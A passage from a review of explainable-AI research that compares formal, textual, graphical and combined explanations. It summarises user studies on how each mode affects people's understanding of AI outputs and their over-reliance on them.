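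This makes the case against formal explanations weaker than it appears from the 45% figure, since users usually have to read a formula, not write one. But reading it correctly may not be enough to work out what the system could do next. That requires the same reasoning about many cases that people found so hard in the capture-the-flag game.

Better tools may help people write formulas. In VISPEC, a user builds a requirement from blocks on a timeline, and the program translates it into a formula. Hoxha and colleagues gave 20 students and 10 engineers from industry a 90-second tutorial and ten requirements to enter. Experts in logic graded the formulas from 1 to 5; students averaged 4.43 and engineers 4.76. The students did clearly worse on only one requirement, where the right answer was "the car goes over 80 and then..." rather than "if the car goes over 80, then...".

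The study had no comparison group writing raw formulas, so it doesn't show how much the pictures helped. The participants also started from clear English sentences, which removed much of the difficulty. VISPEC is still useful for research on modes because each picture corresponds to exactly one formula. The two carry the same information, so an experiment could compare how well people read them.

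### Longer rules and impressive numbers

Most rule-based explanations are simpler than these formulas, and designers usually try to keep them short. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested which kinds of complexity affect users most. Participants used sets of if-then rules in two domains to predict a system's output, check a proposed output, or decide whether a change to the input would change the output. More complex rules mainly slowed participants down and had less effect on their accuracy. The largest delays came from new concepts that the rules defined and then reused. Shortening a rule by inventing an abbreviation could therefore make it harder to use.

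Short rules aren't always more convincing, either. For *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) collected about 3,000 judgments of rules from online workers. They found no strong preference for shorter rules and, in some domains, a weak preference for longer ones. This is a problem for sufficient reasons, which leave out every superfluous fact, because a customer might be more persuaded by five facts than by the two that guaranteed the decision. It is still better to give her just the two, since the other three would make the decision seem better supported than it was.

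People can also trust mathematical output they don't understand. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed people three robots that explained their movements differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced what it was doing, and one displayed the numbers it had computed for its possible actions, without explaining what they measured. People trusted these numbers too much, whether or not they had a background in AI.

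Their reasons differed. People with a background in AI tended to assume that the numbers would help diagnose faults, even when they could not say what the numbers meant. Others took the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent. Technical training therefore did not prevent this mistake and may have made it easier to justify. The study concerned bare numbers, so it can't show that logical rules have the same effect, but a formula that users can't read could well impress them in a similar way.

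### Whether a formula satisfies the law

In Case C-203/22 (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether a company can meet a customer's right to an explanation by handing over its formula. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to such decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

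The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step in the decision is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

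Formal explanations can still be useful in law after this ruling, which concerns a complex formula given without further help. A rule with two or three conditions may be intelligible to most customers, and an auditor might need the full formula to check whether the plain explanation is true. But the Court treated intelligibility to the person concerned as part of what the law requires, so a company can't meet its duty to that person just by giving an exact explanation.

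A sufficient reason would not necessarily give the information that the Court suggested. It identifies facts that were enough for the result, which people can easily mistake for facts that were necessary. In the train example, the red signal and the speed guaranteed braking, but the train would also have braked at a lower speed, because the driver had pressed the button. An explanation of what would have changed the result has to cover every way of reaching that result.

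### Explanations for another machine

These reading problems do not arise if the addressee is a program. Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler (2022) give a formal account of explanation in *Self-Explanation in Systems of Systems*, in which the addressee may be a person or another technical system. Fey and Drechsler had earlier proposed a way to explain a system's actions to users and designers in *Self-Explaining Digital Systems*, with a robot controller as the test case.

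According to Akbari and Drechsler (2026), in *On the Origins of Self-Explainability in Cyber-Physical Systems*, the 2022 account keeps the explainer, the addressee and the component that produces the explanation separate. It represents what each of them believes and resolves the inconsistencies between them. An explanation can then work as an update to the addressee's knowledge base, the set of statements that it treats as true. In its simplest form, the update is

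$$K' = (K \setminus R) \cup E, \qquad K' \models o$$

K is the old knowledge base, R is what the addressee has to give up, E is the explanation, and o is the behaviour the addressee did not expect. The new knowledge base K′ must be free of contradictions, and o must follow from it.

For example, suppose a wind park's control software orders a turbine to operate normally, but the turbine adjusts its blades instead. R contains the software's belief that the turbine follows every command. E contains the fact that the wind is above the safe limit and the rule that the turbine adjusts its blades in such wind. From these two statements, the software can derive what the turbine did and predict what it will do next time.

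Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026), in *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, provide an algorithm that finds such explanations and use the wind park as one of their two cases. They model the park's view of the turbine and the turbine's own behaviour as Mealy machines. These are models in which the current state and the input together determine the output and the next state. The algorithm then works as follows:

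1. Combine both models with the park's command, the turbine's assumptions about itself and its surroundings, and the requirement that the turbine behave as ordered.
2. Ask a solver whether all of this can be true together. If it can, there is nothing to explain.
3. If it can't, have the solver return a set of statements that contradict each other.
4. From that set, remove the turbine's assumption with the highest weight, which the designer has chosen, and add it to the explanation.
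5. Repeat from step 2 until the contradiction is gone.

In the example, the algorithm removes "wind speed exceeds 100 m/s" and returns it as the explanation. The threshold is a toy value that even the strongest hurricanes rarely approach. The published list of conflicting statements includes the rule about adjusting the blades but omits the wind speed. This looks like a slip, because the rule does not apply in calm weather.

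The algorithm could also have resolved the contradiction by removing the blade rule. Which answer is more useful depends on whether the park's software already contains that rule. If it does, the wind speed is the missing information. If it doesn't, the software receives the fact that the wind is strong but cannot connect it to the turbine's failure to follow the command. Even an explanation given to a machine can therefore be true and relevant but too incomplete for the machine to work out what happened. Alkhiyami and colleagues use the weights to choose an explanation and leave the search for all the minimal explanations to future work.

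In the second case, autonomous vehicles explain to a traffic controller why they stopped. The algorithm took 0.07 seconds with one vehicle and 0.60 seconds with ten. More detailed models took much longer. A turbine model with 10 internal states took 0.22 seconds, while one with 31 took 71.52 seconds. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider it infeasible to solve such problems in real time and plan to store explanations for expected situations in advance. That would make the system faster, but it would have no stored explanation for the unexpected situations where one is most valuable.

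An engineer can test fairly directly whether a machine has understood an explanation, by checking whether it now predicts the other machine's behaviour. The two cases don't include this test. They show that the algorithm finds the responsible assumption, but not that the park or the traffic controller performs any better afterwards.

### Proofs that certify without explaining

A sufficient reason guarantees an output only if no counterexample exists. For a large model, a person can't confirm this by inspection, so she has to trust the solver or ask for a proof. A second program can check each step of the proof against a small set of logical rules, as proof assistants such as Lean do for mathematics. If the checker is sound and the formal statement matches what its author meant, a successful check is excellent evidence that the result is true.

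A proof may not help anyone understand why a statement is true. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) studied whether the positive whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. For example, 3, 4 and 5 must not all be red. Their program found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof of impossibility takes up about 200 terabytes. A program can check it, but no one could read it, and it gives no insight into why the colouring fails at 7,825.

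The mathematician William Thurston (1994) discussed the controversy over the computer proof of the four colour theorem in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought it arose because mathematicians wanted a proof that people could understand, as well as to know that the theorem was true, and that it had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

Producing a machine-checked proof can sometimes lead to understanding. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for volunteers to formalise a difficult theorem of his, because he was not completely sure of its proof. They worked through the argument in Lean, and he later wrote that the project had shown him what made the proof work. But the insight came from people breaking the argument into steps and discussing them. Someone told only that the proof had passed Lean's checks would have learned little beyond the fact that the theorem was true.

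Smaller proofs can serve as explanations. *Explaining Description Logic Reasoning* (Borgwardt, 2026) describes tools for databases of logical statements, such as definitions of diseases. If a program concludes that one disease is a kind of another, the simplest explanation is a justification, a minimal set of statements from which the conclusion follows. It resembles a sufficient reason, with statements in place of input values. A justification is often enough, but readers have to combine the statements themselves. In one comparison in the paper, the justifications contained 10.7 statements on average and up to 25. A proof also includes the intermediate steps between the statements and the conclusion.

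If a conclusion doesn't follow from the statements, there is no proof to show. The program can instead construct a counterexample, which is a situation where all the statements are true and the conclusion is false. In a medical example, the full counterexample contained so many linked objects that the researchers cut it down to the relevant part.

In user studies that Borgwardt summarises, people preferred short, tree-shaped, interactive proofs, though individual preferences varied. Scores on an intelligence test predicted how well people worked with the proofs. He concludes that formal explanations are mainly useful for experts and lists explaining the underlying logics to laypeople as future work.

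One solution is to have a language model put the proof into words, but the model can introduce errors. Borgwardt's team tried this for a drone that has to warn its human operator of danger. A program proves that there is a risk, and the language model turns the proof into a short message. One message warned of internal damage because of a "high temperature of 30 degrees Celsius" and added that this was probably because the drone was flying. The team found that the messages were inconsistent and sometimes contained invented details. The operator, who reads only the message, can't rely on the proof checker to catch these errors, because it checks only the formal steps.

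## Text against diagrams and charts: experiments that compare modes directly

A bank or hospital that wants to explain its AI's decisions needs to know whether people do better with text or pictures. Separate tests of each mode can't show this, because their tasks and readers differ. A fair comparison gives similar people the same task and the same content in different modes, but few experiments do this. One of the best tested Graphionale, a program that displays a language model's reasoning as a diagram. The diagrams helped people reject wrong answers to word problems but led to worse decisions on picture puzzles. On both tasks, people gave higher ratings to the format they did worse with.

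### One argument map, two explanations

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds each explanation from an argument map, where each statement has its own box and arrows show which statements support or contradict others. A language model, GPT-5.4, first writes a map that supports a given answer to a question, even a wrong answer if the researchers supply one. The system then turns the same map into a text and a graph.

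Suppose Anna got up at 5am, walked to a statue until 6am and drove until 7am, and the question is when she could have visited a park that closes at 8am. The two versions might look like this:

| Part of the map | Text | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Anna was walking to the statue from 5am to 6am." | A box with "5am–6am", "walking toward" and "statue" |
| Objection | "However, this rules out a visit to the park at that time." | A coloured arrow from that box to "park, 5am–6am" |
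| Conclusion | A heading: "Anna visited the park between 7am and 8am" | A last box: "answer: 7am–8am" |

The text has headings and bullet points, like a typical chatbot answer. Each box in the graph shows only a few words until the user hovers over it, and users can open or close whole branches of the argument. Wang and colleagues added these features after ten people tried an early version and some complained that the boxes were as tiring as the text, or that there were far too many.

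The two versions contain nearly the same information, since a user who opens every box can read the same statements as in the text. But unlike the text, the graph starts out shortened and responds to the mouse, so a difference in results could come from the layout, the shortening or the interaction. The graph also consists mostly of words, and in the picture puzzles both versions could include the same small drawings. Graphionale therefore compares two ways of arranging words more than it compares words with pictures.

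### Better on word problems, worse on picture puzzles

Wang and colleagues tested 204 people online. Each person saw only one format and one kind of problem, which made four groups of 46 to 57 people. In the verbal problems, participants worked out when something could have happened, put seven objects in order, or tracked seven objects as people swapped them. In the visual puzzles, they chose the shape missing from a grid.

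Each participant did 15 problems, five easy and ten hard. For each problem, they gave an initial answer, read the explanation, and then gave a final answer. In five of the 15 problems, the explanation supported a wrong answer.

The researchers call their measures "trust calibration", but they measured what people decided, not how confident they were. This report calls the main outcomes appropriate reliance and over-reliance. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each rate was with the graph than with the text. The three approximate values follow from the interaction terms in the published statistics.

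| Measure | Verbal problems | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones | about +3 (not significant) | −16.5 |
| Accepting a wrong answer | −14.4 | about +11 (not significant) |
| Rejecting a right answer | about +3 (not significant) | +18.6 |
| Replacing a wrong answer with the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |

The effect of the format differed significantly between the two kinds of problem on all four measures. On verbal problems, the graph helped only when the problem was hard, where it reduced over-reliance by 19.9 points, or about 0.8 of the four wrong answers each person saw. On visual puzzles, the graph made decisions worse at both levels of difficulty.

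On verbal problems, the graph helped only when the explanation was wrong. Only a third of the explanations were wrong, so an improvement of 14 points on those adds about 5 points to the overall rate of good decisions, and the slight rise in rejected right answers offsets part of that gain. If these estimates are accurate, the graph would stop improving decisions overall once the AI was wrong less than about 15% of the time. The estimate for rejected right answers is too uncertain to take that threshold literally, but it shows why a designer needs to know the AI's error rate before choosing a format that mainly helps users catch errors.

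Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by how well the graph matches the problem. In a word problem, each box can hold one step of the logic, and the arrows show which steps depend on others. In a picture puzzle, the user has to translate shapes into phrases such as "left size: M-S-L cycle" and then match these to the grid. This fits Larkin and Simon's account, in which diagrams save effort by putting related things next to each other. The argument graph puts related statements together but separates them from the shapes they describe. Participants asked for highlights on the puzzle itself, including about a quarter of those who had the text.

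The kind of mistake in an explanation may also matter. Two coders examined a sample of explanations for wrong answers and found that those for verbal problems tended to draw a bad conclusion from sound evidence, while those for visual puzzles more often contained false statements about the picture. An argument graph is well suited to exposing a bad conclusion, because the user can follow an arrow and ask whether the step makes sense, but it shows false statements in the same way as true ones. Testing verbal problems with explanations that contain false evidence would help to show whether the kind of problem or the kind of mistake caused the reversal.

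Wang and colleagues also suggest that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding in the visual puzzles, which made flawed reasoning more credible. People did spend less time on each puzzle with the graph (28.2 seconds, against 36.7 with the text), and they rated it as more helpful. But people who find an explanation too convincing should accept more of its right answers as well as its wrong ones, and with the graph they rejected nearly two more right answers out of ten than with the text. They may have been unable to connect the boxes with the shapes and fallen back on their own answers, though that wouldn't explain the good ratings.

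Different people saw each format, so differences between the groups could also account for some of this. Wang and colleagues recorded everyone's first answers but don't report adjusting for how many were right. If the visual graph group happened to be worse at such puzzles, its members would have had more trouble recognising right answers in any format.

### Ratings that point the other way

After the last problem, participants rated their experience on seven-point scales. On verbal problems, the graph scored 0.76 points lower than the text for satisfaction, 0.72 lower for usability and 0.82 lower for how much people felt they had learned. On visual puzzles, it scored 0.74 points higher for satisfaction, 0.68 higher for helpfulness and 0.99 higher for engagement. People found the graph more demanding for both types of problem.

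Nobody tried both formats, so these are not strictly preferences. But a company that tested each format on a separate group and kept the higher-rated one would have chosen wrongly both times.

On verbal problems, the low ratings may result from the graph's success. Of the people who used the graph on these problems, 22.8% tied their confidence in the design to whether the AI reasoned correctly, compared with 5.9% on visual puzzles. One wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." Someone who notices that an explanation is wrong has good reason to be less satisfied with it, so satisfaction is a poor measure of how well a tool helps people find errors.

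The effect also depended on need for cognition, which is how much people enjoy effortful thinking. The graph made people who scored high on this trait accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Their overall rate of good decisions did not change significantly more than other people's. Wang and colleagues conclude that people benefit from the graph only if they make an effort. The graph may also have made these people more suspicious in general, without making them much better judges.

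### Plain reasoning against interactive displays

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, also found that a graph helps people detect mistakes in reasoning. They asked 125 students at two American universities to check solutions to school maths problems. One problem was to find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. The correct solution is to convert the sides to 5 and 10 feet and multiply them to get 50.

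Each student saw ten solutions in one of four displays. The plain display showed the steps as ordinary text. The interactive text highlighted important numbers in colour and revealed one step at a time. The interactive program showed the steps as lines of simple code, such as "width = 10 × 6 / 12", and the interactive graph connected the values with arrows. A language model generated all four displays from the same labelled steps, so the reasoning was the same in each.

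| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Participants did statistically significantly better with all three interactive displays than with plain text, both at judging solutions and at finding the wrong step. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the graph came first, but its lead over the other interactive displays in judging solutions was not significant. No two displays differed significantly in the time participants took.

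The graph differed from plain text in interactivity as well as mode, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of mode. The interactive displays also had a problem summary, matching colours and buttons for moving through the solution. The interactive text is a more useful comparison because it had these features but kept the reasoning in sentences. It improved on plain text by 7.1 points in judging solutions, compared with 12.1 for the graph, and by 13.2 points in finding the wrong step, compared with 19.1. Most of the improvement therefore did not require changing the mode. The graph may have added a little more, but this experiment can't establish that. The graph display also had supporting text underneath, so it wasn't purely visual.

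Judging solutions correctly is a weak measure here, because nine of the ten solutions each student judged were wrong. A student who always answered "incorrect" would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. The interactive displays might therefore have raised scores partly by making students more suspicious. Finding the wrong step is better evidence, because a suspicious student still has to identify where the error is.

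Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same overall test result for the judgments, the wrong steps and the times, and at least two of these are probably copying mistakes. The comparisons between pairs of displays are a safer basis for the conclusions, because their values differ between the judgments and the wrong steps.

This is one of the few direct comparisons that include something close to formal output. The program display did about as well as the other interactive ones, which is encouraging after the poor results with temporal logic. But the students had all taken maths beyond high school, and each line of code described a single calculation. They had to check whether a few steps were right, whereas people who read a logical specification have to consider everything it allows.

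Students gave plain text the lowest ratings. They were most satisfied with the graph and said they would most like to study maths with the interactive text. Plain text was also the least effective display in this experiment, so people's ratings are not always misleading.

### Whether text suits laypeople or experts

In *Visual, Textual or Hybrid*, Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021) asked people with different levels of expertise to interpret explanations of a model's predictions. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood them significantly less well than the textual ones. The researchers suggested that confirmation bias may have contributed, with people seeing in the charts what they already expected. The result partly supports the intuitive choice of giving laypeople text and experts charts.

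Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, found instead that text had an advantage among experts. They first interviewed 12 people about a diagram that explained a book recommendation by linking readers to books. Experts called it easy to interpret and saw no need to put it into words. Interviewees at every level of expertise wanted more information about the books, so the researchers redesigned the diagram around books rather than readers.

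They then showed 66 people a book recommendation with three explanations in random order. The text said the book was similar to three others the person had read. The graph used links to show which books had readers in common, and colours to show similar genres, authors and other characteristics. The third explanation was a SHAP chart of the features behind the recommendation.

Participants scored significantly higher with text than with the graph on what the researchers call objective understanding (p = .046). The difference was also significant among the 23 people who considered themselves experts in AI (p = .022). But the researchers had improved the graph in response to users' requests, and when participants ranked the three designs, 29 of the 66 put it first, more than chose either of the others.

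However, the test of understanding seems biased towards text. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the system, including one that it had recommended the book for its similarity to books they had chosen earlier. The text explanation stated this almost word for word. Participants who saw the graph had to infer it from colours and links, which also suggested that other readers' choices mattered. The higher score for text may show only that people can repeat a sentence they have just read. It doesn't show that the text described the recommender more faithfully, or that people could predict what it would recommend next.

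Delarue and colleagues suggest that experts may have their own theories about how a recommender works, and that a detailed graph can contradict these more easily than a vague sentence. That is possible, but the experiment gives little reason to think that expertise caused the difference. Only 11 participants were non-experts, so the experiment could easily have missed a similar advantage for text in that group. Expertise also meant self-rated familiarity with AI, so a librarian who knows thousands of novels could have counted as a non-expert.

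The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both, at least one group understood text better than a picture, and people often preferred the picture. But the studies don't show which mode suits which level of expertise. To find out, researchers would need large groups of laypeople and experts, the same content in both modes, and questions that neither explanation answers outright.

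### Simple explanations in a search assistant

The mode may hardly matter for very short explanations. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) studied an assistant that answers a question in up to three sentences and adds its sources, its confidence and any limitations of the answer. Of the 160 online workers they recruited, 128 received explanations. Half of these read the confidence and limitations as sentences at the end of the answer. The other half saw the confidence as phone-style signal bars and the limitations in a separate element like a warning label.

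Presentation had no significant effect on how useful people found the answers (p = .872) or how satisfied they were with them (p = .071), but it did affect how much they felt the assistant had helped them realise an answer's limitations. The content was nearly the same in both modes, although a percentage is more precise than a number of bars.

The two groups also rated the support for the answers differently, even though the sources looked the same in both. Łajewska and colleagues suggest their question was ambiguous because it didn't mention sources. The groups may also have differed in how generously they rated. Either way, the effect on the ratings for limitations deserves some caution, because ratings on the same questionnaire also differed where the display was identical.

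All the outcomes were people's own ratings, so the study can't show whether either mode helped people reject bad answers. The study deliberately included answers that contained factual errors, favoured one side of a controversy or covered only part of the question. The workers weren't very good at recognising these problems, which had no significant effect on their ratings for factuality, fairness or completeness. Two modes could therefore get equal ratings in such a study and still differ considerably in how they affect what people believe.

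Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, measured how accurately 375 people judged the credibility of statements with an AI's help. Text and audio explanations were more effective than graphical ones. Since the audio was spoken language, this suggests that words were an advantage whether people read or heard them.

### Which results hold up

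The four experiments described in most detail differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Experiment | Task and addressee | Was the content equal? | Outcome | Better mode | Higher-rated mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, verbal | Logic problems, general public | Nearly, but only the graph was shortened and interactive | Rejecting and correcting wrong answers | Graph | Text |
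| Wang and colleagues, visual | Shape puzzles, general public | Nearly, with the same differences | Accepting right answers and correcting wrong ones | Text | Graph |
| Zhou and colleagues | Checking maths solutions, students | The reasoning was, but the displays had different features | Finding the wrong step | Interactive displays over plain text | Mostly interactive displays |
| Delarue and colleagues | Book recommendations, mixed expertise in AI | No | Agreement with statements about the system | Text over graph | Graph |
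| Łajewska and colleagues | Search answers, online workers | Nearly | Ratings of usefulness | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The evidence doesn't support a general claim that either text or diagrams are better. Counting wins wouldn't settle the matter, because the experiments tested the modes on different things. A sentence that states why the system recommended a book will do well when users are tested on that reason, while a graph that separates the steps of an argument will do well when one of the steps is wrong. In both cases, the winning explanation made the tested information easy to find.

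Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both found that people spot errors in a long argument more easily when the display separates its steps. The two studies used different problems and different kinds of participants. A graph can separate the steps, but the interactive text in the maths experiment achieved much of the same benefit. A designer who can't produce a good diagram could therefore start by dividing the text into steps and letting the reader move through them.

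The claim that argument graphs harm decisions about pictures is less certain. The effect was large, but it comes from one experiment with one kind of puzzle and one kind of graph, and Wang and colleagues warn against extending it to other visual explanations. A drawing on top of the picture, for example, might work much better than a graph of boxes and phrases, which is a poor guide to a picture.

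Several experiments found a gap between what people prefer and what helps them. It appeared in both halves of the Graphionale experiment, among Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert's lay users and, if the test of understanding is fair, in the book study. People who tried different heat maps or different versions of a logical formula also preferred formats that didn't improve their performance. The maths experiment is an exception, so a low rating doesn't show that an explanation works well. Designers can use ratings to predict whether people will want to use an explanation, but they need a separate test of whether it improves decisions.

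## Combining modes: when a picture and a text help each other

A chart and a sentence can help each other when each supplies something the other lacks. If a bank writes "neither would have been enough alone" under the loan chart, the customer learns which rule applied, something the bars don't show, and can still compare the contributions at a glance.

The best evidence for a similar benefit outside a toy example comes from Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. Written explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, and adding a heat map reduced this effect. But clinicians' overall accuracy did not differ significantly whether they had text, heat maps, both or neither, so combining modes isn't automatically an improvement.

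### Three ways to combine text and images

| Arrangement | How a program makes it | Self-explaining system |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | It derives the text and the image separately from one model | García-Méndez and colleagues: a decision-tree graph with a sentence |
| Captioned | It makes the image first and then writes a text about it | No clear example |
| Linked | It ties statements to marked parts of the image | A detector of camouflaged objects that adds percentages for particular parts to its heat map |

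The examples come from the review by Beyer and colleagues. The phishing classifier is the only system in the review that uses a language model, so the review has no clear case of a language model captioning a system's own charts.

How the text and image are arranged affects what can go wrong. A parallel text and image can contradict each other, for instance when the heat map highlights the left lung while the sentence describes the right one. A caption repeats any mistake in the image and can add new ones. Linked statements are easier to follow because readers don't have to search for the part of the image that each one describes. But if the program writes its text from the marked regions, the text and image will agree even when both misrepresent the decision.

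### An early system that points and explains

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, describe their system as the first that could both justify its decisions in words and point to the evidence. It answered questions about photographs and recognised activities such as mowing a lawn. Asked whether a meal was healthy, it answered "no", mentioned the hot dog and toppings, and highlighted the hot dog. It worked in four steps:

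1. One part of the system, the answering network, combines the photograph with the question and chooses an answer.
2. The explanation network combines the photograph, question and answer into a 14-by-14 grid of weights, which the user sees as a heat map.
3. It uses these weights to emphasise some parts of the photograph over others.
4. It writes a reason from the weighted photograph, the question and the answer, one word at a time.

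Step 3 is a weighted sum,

$$\sum_{n,m} \alpha_{n,m}\, f(n,m)$$

where α is the weight of a cell and f is the network's numerical description of that part of the photograph. The text therefore depends on the highlighted regions, which makes this a linked explanation. Park and colleagues trained the explanation network on reasons that people had written, without showing it any marked regions. It learned where to point because pointing well helped it to write similar reasons.

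Some pictures suited one mode better than the other. Asked whether a man was leaning forward, the system wrote "because he is riding a wave", which was less informative than the heat map. The text was more helpful when the question was whether it was cloudy, because it mentioned a clear blue sky, while a few highlighted patches of sky did not show whether it was.

Park and colleagues also asked people to guess whether the system had answered correctly, which it had in half the cases. People saw the photograph, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the system's answer.

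| Explanation | Correct guesses, questions about photographs | Correct guesses, activities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Text from a version that could not point | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Text and heat map | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The combination did best, but the two versions of the system also wrote different sentences. On activities, judges considered the system's reasons at least as good as human ones in 38.2% of cases when it could point, compared with 21.4% when it could not. Better text may therefore account for some of the improvement. An explanation can also reveal the system's answer. In one case the system wrongly answered "vacuuming" and justified this in words, so anyone who knew the correct answer could tell from the justification that the system was wrong without learning why.

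A more serious problem is that the heat map came from the explanation network. Park and colleagues compared both networks' maps with regions that people had marked as evidence. For activities, the correlation was 0.39 for the explanation network's map but only 0.01 for the answering network's map. They present this as an improvement, and the higher correlation probably did make the explanations more plausible. But the difference also suggests that the system highlighted places the answering network had not focused on. This is a good reason to doubt that the explanations were faithful, though it isn't proof, because such maps are an imperfect guide to what mattered in a network.

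### Four combinations of advice and explanation

Kayser and colleagues tested a parallel combination on 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, advice with a heat map, advice with text, and advice with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

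The researchers chose the images so that the advice was right 70% of the time. The same image classifier gave all the advice, but they told participants that each condition used a different AI model, so that a bad experience with one would not affect the next. Grad-CAM produced the heat maps, and a text generator attached to the classifier wrote a sentence from the classifier's finding and its representation of the image.

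Three radiologists had rated the correctness of each explanation, and the researchers split the explanations into a less correct half and a more correct half. This gives four combinations:

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing: errors in the explanation can expose the mistake | Misleading: accurate details make the mistake believable |
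| Right advice | Confusing: errors in the explanation cast doubt on good advice | Convincing: accurate details support good advice |

In a misleading case, a sentence might give the correct position and size of a cloudy area in the lung and be wrong only in attributing it to a haemorrhage.

Kayser and colleagues report most results as differences in participants' accuracy, estimated with a statistical model that accounts for each person's skill and each image's difficulty.

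| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice | Text against both modes | −7.3 |
| All wrong advice | Text against heat map | −6.2 |
| Confusing | Text against both modes | +5.7 |
| Confusing | Text against heat map | +6.6 |
| Revealing and convincing together | Both modes against text | +7.1 |
| Revealing and convincing together | Both modes against heat map | +4.5 |
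| Revealing and convincing together | Both modes against no explanation | +6.3 |

In the revealing and convincing cases, accuracy was 76.5% with text alone. The differences imply about 77% with no explanation, 79% with a heat map and 84% with both.

Text therefore increased over-reliance. The effect was clearest in the misleading cases, where participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI when given text than when given no explanation. But text also made them accept more correct advice. Because 70% of the advice was correct, a gain of about 3 points on correct advice offsets a loss of 7 points on wrong advice, so overall accuracy barely changed. The difference might still matter in a hospital, where accepting a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than doubting a correct one.

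Participants with text agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Both figures are below the AI's accuracy of 70%, so even with text people did not agree too often overall. But they agreed with too much wrong advice and too little right advice, which the total agreement rate does not show.

Some of these differences were no longer statistically significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. They report that the benefit of combining modes in the revealing and convincing cases remained significant, which makes it the most secure result. It is hard to use, though, because a hospital can't show explanations only when their correctness matches that of the advice without knowing in advance when the AI is wrong. When the correctness of the explanation and the advice did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with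 heat maps and by 3.9 points with both modes, although the second drop was not quite significant (p = .06).

Making explanations more accurate can do harm if the advice is wrong and the accurate details make it more believable. Developers would also need to make the flaws in wrong advice easier to see.

### Why adding a heat map reduced over-reliance

Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may rely on written explanations because the text sounds assertive or human. Their generator was trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so its output probably read much like a colleague's. It also treated the classifier's finding as correct, so it produced reasons for that finding even when the finding was wrong.

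A clinician can compare a heat map with the text. If the text describes fluid at the base of the lung but the map highlights an area near the top, she has a reason to look again. The results partly support this account. When participants correctly rejected advice, they rated less correct heat maps as more useful, which suggests that bad maps had helped them notice mistakes. But this pattern did not appear when participants had both modes, where it would have been the best evidence that comparing them helps.

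The heat map may also have made people warier in general. Participants thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were equally accurate. General wariness would explain why people with both modes accepted less wrong advice than people with text alone, and less right advice in the confusing cases. It doesn't easily explain why people with both modes did better than people with no explanation in the revealing and convincing cases. Both accounts may be partly right, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

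The benefit could also be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose cases whose explanations varied widely in correctness, so bad explanations were probably more common than they would be in a hospital. Chapagai and colleagues found that a heat map's position on the chest barely helped to predict errors once the model's confidence was known. If most wrong advice comes with a reasonable-looking map, there will rarely be a contradiction for clinicians to notice.

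### How much the age of the model matters

This 2024 study used a specialised model to write short radiology explanations. Current language models can write longer answers and respond to questions, which could increase or reduce over-reliance. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them recognise correct answers, so longer text might lead clinicians to accept more mistakes. However, Truss and colleagues cite later medical research in which a language model's written reasoning improved diagnostic performance compared with its standard output.

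The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to current systems. The general risk is more likely to persist, because it depends on how people respond to a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Better models might make such reasons harder to reject. The study is also limited because its participants were volunteers who used the system in one online session. Radiologists who worked with it for months might learn when to ignore its text.

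### Captions for charts

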